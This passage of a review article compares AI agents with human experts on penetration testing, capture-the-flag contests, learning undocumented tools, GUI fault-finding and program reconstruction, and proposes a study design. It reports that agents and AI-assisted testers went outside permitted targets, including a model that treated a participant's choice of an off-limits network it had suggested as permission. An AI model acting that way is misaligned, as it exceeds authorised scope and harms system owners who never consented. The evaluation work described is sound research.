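*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger experiment with a newer model. The researchers built a test network with an outer zone that anyone could reach and internal networks behind it. Forty people each spent eight hours attacking an identical copy. The researchers paired the participants by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the other could not use any language model. The same agent also attacked the network once on its own. The scores count only severity, on the same scale of 1 to 8.

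| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Had findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings and a higher score. The agent alone also scored far above the average for people without AI, but never got past the outer zone. It spent its time on one web application, where it kept finding weaknesses. Of the 13 AI-assisted people who reached the internal networks, 12 got in through a different application. One of those 12 had been stuck on the same application as the agent before telling the model to switch.

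Participants also influenced when the work stopped. In two sessions, the model concluded that it had no promising options left. One participant accepted this and stopped. The other told it to keep exploring, and it eventually reached the internal machines.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can get further than either alone. There is strong evidence that people do better with AI, but the evidence about the agent alone is weak because it comes from a single run. An agent that could reach the internal networks half the time would have a 50% chance of failing that run. The model was also far from the best available, as its low scores on ChiProgramBench show.

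A person working without AI had the highest score, 158, while the highest score among people with AI was 135. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, and 11 of these were of high or critical severity.

Using AI greatly increased the number of candidate findings that experts had to check, but only slightly increased the share they rejected. They rejected 25.5% of the 411 findings from people with AI and, based on the reported averages, about 19% of the 139 from people without it. Some of the rejected findings were real but repeated another finding.

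Staying within the permitted targets was a bigger problem. People with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the agreed scope, compared with eight by people without it. However, four people accounted for 87% of the 505. In one session, the model suggested an off-limits network as an option, the participant selected it, and the model treated this as permission. No agent went outside the agreed scope in the ARTEMIS study, where staff watched the agents continuously.

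### Agents and human teams in a live contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with student teams in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. The 17 challenges included websites, network services and files to analyse. All were new, so the agents could not have seen published solutions. The researchers tested four agents, each with three Claude models, and allowed up to three attempts at each challenge.

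The best agent, a commercial security assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the challenges and earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

Of the 95 people who took part, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered the same Claude models. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest, so the group is not a baseline of professionals working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the agents' advantage to the way people used the assistant. Inexperienced users wrote vague requests and sometimes kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work, while an agent wrote its own instructions and ran its own tools.

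The paper concludes that reverse engineering was the only category in which people did better than agents, with a solve rate about 10 percentage points higher. The evidence for this is weak because there were only three such challenges, and the agents' average of 17% includes combinations that solved none. The two best combinations each solved two of the three, while the reported gap implies that human teams averaged about 27%. The paper also reports exactly the same gap, in the agents' favour, for cryptography and forensics, so at least one of the figures may be a copying error.

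Some agents had trouble with two websites because solving them required remembering earlier steps. This is a form of the hidden state that complicates circuits and games. The best agent solved both websites, while two agents designed for security contests solved neither, largely because their tools could not maintain an interactive session.

The best agent also failed on a graphical program. Its environment had no display, and it used up its budget trying to make the program run. When the agent's developers retried the challenge with a human supervisor, the supervisor told the agent to read the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The agent then found the flag. With this kind of help it solved two more challenges, which would have been enough for first place, but the human teams did not get a second try.

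Results also depend heavily on the contest. In one described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), four of seven agents solved 19 of 20 challenges. In a harder contest in the same paper, the best agent solved 20 of 62 and ranked 859th.

### Learning what an undocumented tool does

Most people who study an unfamiliar service want to use it rather than break into it. An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can send to another, and programmers often have to work with one whose documentation is missing or wrong. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn how such tools work by calling them.

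ToolObserver has an agent attempt a task with the poorly documented tools. A second model then reads the record of the attempt and writes better documentation, which the agent uses in its next attempt. In tests with simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather, agents that had a description of each function but not its required inputs kept calling the functions with no inputs and solved nothing. After practice with ToolObserver, they solved 86% of the tasks, compared with 95% with full documentation. The process usually took two or three rounds.

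Agents learned much less about tools whose quality was harder to judge from individual calls. In one test, the tools were chess engines that differed in strength or suited different stages of the game, and the agent had to choose one for each move. In another, they were search engines that covered different subjects. GPT-5 achieved these results:

| Task and measure | No documentation | After practice | Full documentation |
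|---|---|---|---|
| Engines for different stages: best engine chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Engines of different strength: best engine chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Subject search engines: questions answered correctly | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Same, with a general search engine added: questions answered correctly | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-5 barely learned which of three chess engines was strongest, choosing it less often than chance. Hallinan and colleagues point out that a weaker engine is often good enough to win. Even so, GPT-5's Elo chess rating was about 1,756 after practice, compared with 2,341 with full documentation. A single good move is weak evidence of an engine's strength, so GPT-5 would have needed to compare the engines systematically over many positions.

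The researchers also say the last result in the table recovers a significant part of the gap, but it closes only 0.3 of the 6 percentage points. In the chess and search tests, the model that wrote the documentation could even see the correct answers or results of the practice tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may learn more. The study has no human baseline.

### Finding faults through the screen

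An agent that tests an application has to decide for itself whether what it sees is a fault, whereas an agent that rebuilds a program has a reference that is correct by definition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents find faults in *GUITAR-Bench*, by planting 95 defects in 20 web applications, half of them open-source projects and half imitations of commercial products such as Gmail. The agents saw only screenshots and could click, type and scroll. They had 300 actions per application to explore and report anything wrong, with no list of features to test.

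Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects. The same model in a simpler scaffold found 42.1%, and five other models in that scaffold found between 6.3% and 27.4%. These figures don't measure false alarms, which are hard to count because the applications may contain real bugs that nobody planted.

The best agent seldom failed to find the right part of an application. The reported percentages imply this breakdown of the 95 defects:

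| Outcome for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | Defects |
|---|---|
| Reported | 69 |
| Triggered but not recognised as a fault | 10 |
| Reached but not triggered | 11 |
| Never reached | 5 |

In one application, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. An agent entered 421 and noted that the converter worked normally. In another, a dialog box stayed open after the user created an item, when it should have closed. The agent assumed that this was meant to help users create several items in a row. A person could easily make the second mistake, since some applications do work that way.

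Other faults appeared only after a particular combination of actions. One application disabled its "Create" button whenever the search box contained text, and none of the six models in the simple scaffold discovered this. Faults that became visible only after leaving the page were also hard to find, and the best agent found four of the eight.

The best agent found only about three more defects when the limit was raised from 300 to 500 actions. At the standard limit, 18 of the 95 defects were not found by any agent.

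Six people had checked the defects by following written steps, but they already knew what to look for, so their checks were not a human baseline. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compared an agent directly with human testers. The agent, TITAN, detected 82% of the planted bugs, and the people detected about 18%. The people had only five attempts and concentrated on completing the game's tasks, so they may have had little reason to look for bugs. There were also very few bugs: the paper mentions nine, but its percentages fit 11 better, in which case TITAN found nine and the people found two.

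People and agents may also notice different problems. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with bugs that software maintainers had fixed. About 11% of the bugs maintainers fixed appeared only in a specific environment, such as a particular operating system, compared with 0.7% of those the agents found. Maintainers often hear about bugs from users with many different computers, which could explain much of this difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a human tester would do given the same application and time.

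### Reports from practice

Agents that reverse engineer everyday software are already popular. *Reverse Engineer Anything*, an open-source project, connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to disassemblers and decompilers so developers can ask how an application implements a feature. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred the project. Stars indicate interest but don't measure how often the agents' answers are right.

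The security company Intezer had agents rebuild three existing programs, as Zorz (2026) describes in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*. The agents had the shipped files for most of this work, so only the server behind Slack, a workplace messaging service, was a black box. Outsiders cannot download that server, so the agents watched the real application's network traffic, read the public documentation and wrote a compatible replacement. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature.

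Intezer published detailed figures only for the smallest program, a piece of malware. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of its 1,041 functions to functions in the rebuilt version and rated the two files 92.8% similar. The researchers note that these figures describe the programs' structure. They checked behaviour separately by comparing each pair of functions in a readable translation of the machine code. The rebuilt version of Finder, Apple's file manager, still had gaps, including in how it handled files stored online.

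These results show that agents can produce useful copies of some commercial software, but not how reliably they do so. Intezer chose the programs, set its own criteria for success, and did not publish the time or cost. It used no held-out tests like those in ProgramBench, and no engineer attempted the same work without AI. The company advises software makers to protect their programs by scrambling the code, though this kind of protection hardly affected GPT-6 Astra in SRE-Bench.

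## How the cases compare, and how to benchmark agents against people

Intezer set its own standard for its rebuilt programs, so its results are hard to compare with anyone else's. The more formal tests also differ in what they let an investigator do, what they supply and what they count as success:

| Test | Access | Information supplied | Measure of success | Private targets | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
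| CodeARC | Run | Ten examples and two checks by a differential tester | Function passes the differential tester | No | Absent |
| ProgramBench | Run | Documentation | Every hidden test passed | No | Rough guess |
| MirrorCode | Run | Documentation and about two-thirds of the tests | Every test passed, with identical text | 3 of 25 | Estimated |
| ChiProgramBench | Run | Pin list, with a description in one condition | Every hidden test passed, cycle by cycle | No | Absent |
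| ARC-AGI-3 | Run | No instructions | Levels completed in few actions | 110 of 135 | Measured |
| SRE-Bench | Run and read | Material such as a game manual or recorded traffic | Six graded tasks per binary | Yes | Absent |
| RPC and Secrets | Read | Description of the challenge | Seven-point checklist | No | Measured |
| University network | Send requests and log in | Permitted targets and rules | Points for valid weaknesses | Live network | Measured |

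None of these tests gives people private programs that they can only run and then measures how much of the programs' behaviour they understood. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but a player can win a game without learning all its rules.

### Which scores can be compared

Scores are easiest to compare when they come from one study that gave every model the same tasks, instructions and budget. Studies that share a benchmark can still use different instructions. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a paper on how agents reason, used its own instructions for ProgramBench and gave them to every system it tested. Its scores show how those systems compare with one another, but could differ from the official leaderboard's even for the same model.

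Changing the scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when the same tasks were run in a different testing framework, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but o3's task scores were significantly lower in the new framework. On a revised set of tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons in both frameworks.

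Success rates also depend on which runs are counted. In SRE-Bench's public test, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 149 binaries, which is 82% of the 181 runs that Spence and colleagues could grade but only 57% of all 262 runs. None of its runs on games or firmware produced a gradable result, so the 82% doesn't cover the same mix of programs as GPT-5.6 Sol's 31.5%. The 57% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the public version of the model.

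Passing every test means different things in ProgramBench and ChiProgramBench. ProgramBench ignores speed and memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass every test and be far slower than the original. ChiProgramBench also scores the power use, delay and area of circuits that pass every test. Gou and colleagues found that only 11 of the 102 fully correct designs improved on the original by their combined measure.

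### What an all-or-nothing threshold does

If a rebuilt program passes each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability pⁿ. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, and the smallest and largest sets have 224 and 14,645. The chance of a full pass is therefore:

| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
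| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | 0.00004% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

A program that fails one test in a thousand would usually pass the smallest set of tests and almost never pass the largest, so the strict score depends partly on how many tests the examiners wrote.

ProgramBench's softer mark, passing 95% of the tests, still turns a small difference in per-test pass rates into a large difference in success, but at a lower pass rate. With 770 independent tests, a program with a 96% chance of passing each test would reach the mark about nine times in ten, while one with a 94% chance would do so about one time in eight.

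Real tests are correlated, because one mistake often causes several failures. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 independent groups of ten, and the tests in each group pass or fail together. A program with a 99% chance of passing each group has a 46% chance (0.99^77) of passing every test, compared with 0.04% if all 770 tests were independent. If all 770 tests passed or failed together, the chance would be 99%. The average share of tests passed is 99% in all three cases, so the strict score can't be calculated from the average alone.

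SRE-Bench shows how large this effect can be. Each binary had six tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.4% of the tasks in its graded runs. If the tasks had been independent, each with a 61.4% chance of success, Sol would have fully solved about 5% of the binaries and scored zero on 0.3%. Instead, it fully solved 31.5% and scored zero on 16.1%, partly because some binaries, particularly the protected ones, were much harder than others. Reporting the average, the share of full solutions and the share of zeros together gives a much better picture than reporting any one of them.

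Because the tests are correlated, 770 of them also provide less evidence than 770 independent tests would. The 3/n bound on undetected exceptions would be too low if n counted ten versions of the same test as ten tests.

A strict threshold is also very sensitive to bad tests. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not score above 98%. Tests of undiscoverable behavior, like the ones a critic reported for seqtk, cause the same problem within a single ProgramBench task.

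Examiners also need to know that their tests catch mistakes. Gou and colleagues checked this by submitting deliberately faulty circuits, which is a stronger check than measuring line coverage. One circuit's output arrived a cycle late, for example, and another had an inverted bit. Every faulty circuit failed at least one test.

### Matching, explaining and predicting

An investigator can show that they understand a program by writing another that matches it, explaining how it works, or predicting what it will do with new inputs. These methods can give different results for the same person.

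Suppose an investigator discovers that the text utility described at the start leaves lines longer than 4,096 characters unchanged, but writes a replacement program that mistakenly treats a line of exactly 4,096 characters as too long. The program would fail a test on that line, but the investigator would still earn a checklist point for noticing the limit and would correctly predict the output for a line of 5,000 characters.

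Comparing a rebuilt program with the original is precise and easy to automate, and as Yang and colleagues point out, a failed test shows a definite error. The main drawback is that the score measures programming as well as investigation. In Chen and colleagues' sample of failed ProgramBench tests, just over half of the failures occurred even though the specification described the behaviour correctly. This would be a bigger problem when comparing agents with people, who write code much more slowly.

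A checklist can cover purpose and consequences, such as whether a weak key lets an attacker read a secret file. It needs no code, but someone has to decide in advance which facts matter and then judge each explanation. Graders should not know whether a person or an agent wrote the explanation. For example, Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, says on its podcast that Google submitted its International Mathematical Olympiad solutions anonymously and that the judges marked them by the same process as the students' work.

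In a prediction test, examiners cut off the test-taker's access to the program and ask for its output on new inputs. Yin and colleagues tested models and students this way on several kinds of hidden system. Marking is automatic, no one has to write a replacement program, and examiners can choose inputs for which the likely wrong hypotheses give different outputs.

Predictions have weaknesses too. If a program only outputs yes or no, a guesser will be right half the time. People and models may know the rule but make an arithmetic mistake. The question can also be a hint, because anyone asked about an empty line may suspect that it is a special case, though they can no longer run the program to check. Prediction is still probably the fairest main measure for comparing people with agents, along with a short explanation to show whether a correct answer came from knowing the rule.

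### What a sound human baseline needs

A human score means little unless readers know who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the participants' performance, the resources they could use and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why, give another point of comparison, such as expert judgement, and say how they obtained it. These rules would suit reverse engineering equally well.

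Researchers should define the skill level of the human comparison group before they see the results. Lin and colleagues asked applicants about their experience, certificates and published vulnerability discoveries, then selected ten professionals. Doria and colleagues instead picked their reference group after the test, which partly rewards luck. A good study could report results for both the whole group and experts chosen in advance.

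METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures how long tasks take. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It acknowledges that these professionals probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

It is hard to give agents and people equal tools. Yin and colleagues' models couldn't run code, and the people playing ARC-AGI-3 had nowhere to write notes. Some differences are unavoidable, since a person needs a screen and an agent needs text. But both can have the same documentation, the same analysis tools and permission to write scripts, and either both or neither should be able to search the web.

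Prior knowledge is part of the information too, which is why the programs should be new to both sides.

Time limits and pay affect how people work. METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible. That suits a study of how long tasks take, but in a test of understanding it could discourage people from looking for rare exceptions. Time at the keyboard is also a poor measure of effort. Lin and colleagues found no correlation between professionals' success and their active time, measured by their typing. Some started an automatic scan and came back later for the results.

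In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor to HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks, describes a further problem. Participants had reasons to drop tasks when they weren't making progress, most attempts stopped at eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful times. If one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with all times equally likely, and another takes 1 to 100, successful attempts at both average 4.5 hours under an eight-hour limit. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours.

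The success rates, 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, would reveal the difference, so researchers should report failures alongside times. They could also use survival analysis, a statistical method that treats a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. METR notes that this would raise its estimates, but says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. METR also says that its estimates would be about 25% higher if it used the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean.

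Agents need to be tested several times on each task because their results vary. METR runs each agent six times per task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person normally gets one attempt at a program, because they remember what they learned, so the comparable figure for an agent is its average over single attempts. A score that allows four attempts, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, is more like the result of a group in which only one person has to succeed.

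Finally, a comparison should report the cost and number of probes for both sides. An agent that finds an exception after 20 well-chosen probes has worked differently from one that sends a million random inputs, even if their scores are equal. Published baselines often omit more basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

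### Cost and small samples

The obvious objection is that human attempts are expensive. A METR researcher, replying to the HCAST contributor, said that METR had spent more than $150,000 on them. Even so, *Time Horizon 1.1* has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Large reconstructions would cost even more. Ten engineers working for the 2 to 17 weeks that Epoch AI estimates for gotree would cost between $48,000 and $408,000 at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues use for a penetration tester.

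Estimates are cheaper, but they can be badly wrong. The HCAST contributor says METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version. These estimates were based mainly on the hours reported by a tester who was paid more for reporting more hours. But when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks with estimated times, the overall trend hardly changed.

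METR's note explains that its tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in individual times have little effect on a trend across all of them. This is a good defence of METR's small samples, but it doesn't apply to a direct comparison on a few programs. If five of ten people solve a program, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 19% to 81%. If 20 of 40 do, it is about 34% to 66%.

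Small groups can also miss much of what people can find. Lin and colleagues' ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses, but none found more than 13. Most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people.

Researchers disagree about whether imperfect human data is worth using. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these rates are still a better standard for judging progress towards human-level performance than a fixed 50% or 80% success rate, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. That is reasonable if people fail because the tasks are hard, but if they quit because another task pays better, the comparison makes agents look stronger than they are. Giving participants better incentives would do more to resolve this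 problem than changing the statistical method.

The cost is also easier to justify if the human results can be reused. Doria and colleagues, for example, could compare models released in 2026 with human results from 2024 and 2025. This works only while the programs stay out of training data, which is a strong reason to keep them private.

### A proposed study

The design below is a proposal for comparing people and agents directly, and its numbers are starting points that a pilot should test.

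**Programs.** Programmers write 12 new command-line programs of about 2,000 lines each and never publish them. Each program comes with a short manual that explains its purpose and ordinary use. Four of the programs keep state between runs.

**Planted behaviours.** Each program has eight exceptions that the manual doesn't mention. The researchers write a random input generator for each program and set the exceptions so that two occur on average once in 10 generated inputs, two once in 100, two once in 1,000 and two once in 10,000. In each pair, one exception occurs in a case that experienced testers would probably try, such as an empty file, and the other follows an arbitrary rule, such as different rounding for order numbers ending in 00. SRE-Bench's games already contain hidden behaviours, but its scoring ignores how rare they are. If results were reported at each level of rarity, the researchers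 wouldn't have to decide in advance which behaviours an investigator could reasonably discover.

In the run-only condition, investigators can send inputs to the program and see its outputs. In the run-and-read condition, they also get the binary, a decompiler and a debugger. Each session lasts four hours and allows up to 2,000 probes. People and agents can both write scripts, but neither has internet access, and the people can't use language models. The system records every probe.

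Because the number of probes is limited, random testing is a useful baseline for both agents and people. With 2,000 random inputs, there is an 86% chance of triggering a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, and an 18% chance for one that occurs once in 10,000. An investigator who does much better than random testing on the rarest behaviours is choosing probes well.

**People.** The study recruits 48 professionals with at least three years of reverse engineering experience. Each works on four different programs in random order, two in each condition. This gives 192 sessions, with eight people for every combination of program and condition. Participants receive a fixed fee for each full session and a bonus for accuracy, so they gain nothing by finishing early or abandoning a hard program.

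Each agent also makes eight fresh attempts at every combination, for 192 runs. The researchers publish the model, scaffold, reasoning setting and cost, and count refusals and crashes separately from wrong answers.

**Scoring.** When a session ends, the investigator loses access to the program and predicts its output for 40 new inputs. Twenty-four are ordinary, and the other 16 test the planted behaviours, with two inputs for each. Investigators can use their own notes and scripts. They also write a one-page explanation. Graders mark it without knowing who wrote it and deduct points for false claims. To check the questions, the researchers remove each planted behaviour in turn and confirm that the program's outputs change on the relevant inputs. Rebuilding the whole program would be a separate exercise, so that programming speed doesn't affect the main result.

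At $60 an hour, the 768 hours of human sessions would cost about $46,000. SRE-Bench's experts produced about 64 lines of program code an hour, counting all their work on the benchmark. At that rate, the new programs would take about 375 hours and cost another $22,500. Each agent would add about $8,200 if its runs cost $42.50 each, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on SRE-Bench. Recruitment, bonuses and grading would add more, but the total could still be less than METR spent on its human attempts.

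For each level of rarity and type of exception, the study would have 96 human results per condition. If these results were independent, a discovery rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The real margin would be wider because each person contributes several results and some programs are harder than others, and the analysis should allow for both. Before testing whether agents are non-inferior to people, the researchers should also set the largest shortfall they would accept.

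The run-and-read condition may be too easy. In SRE-Bench, two models fully solved every version of a new 1,100-line program at an average cost under $2. If the same happens in the pilot, the programs will have to be longer or include some protection, which will make the human sessions more expensive.

The probe records would help explain any gap. An investigator who never triggers an exception chose probes poorly, while one who triggers it and still predicts the wrong output failed to notice or interpret the evidence. If agents find the empty-file exceptions but miss equally rare arbitrary ones, they are probably relying on knowledge of how programs usually behave. If they match people only when they can read the code, their success on binaries such as RPC and Secrets is weak evidence of how they would do with a service whose code they can't see.
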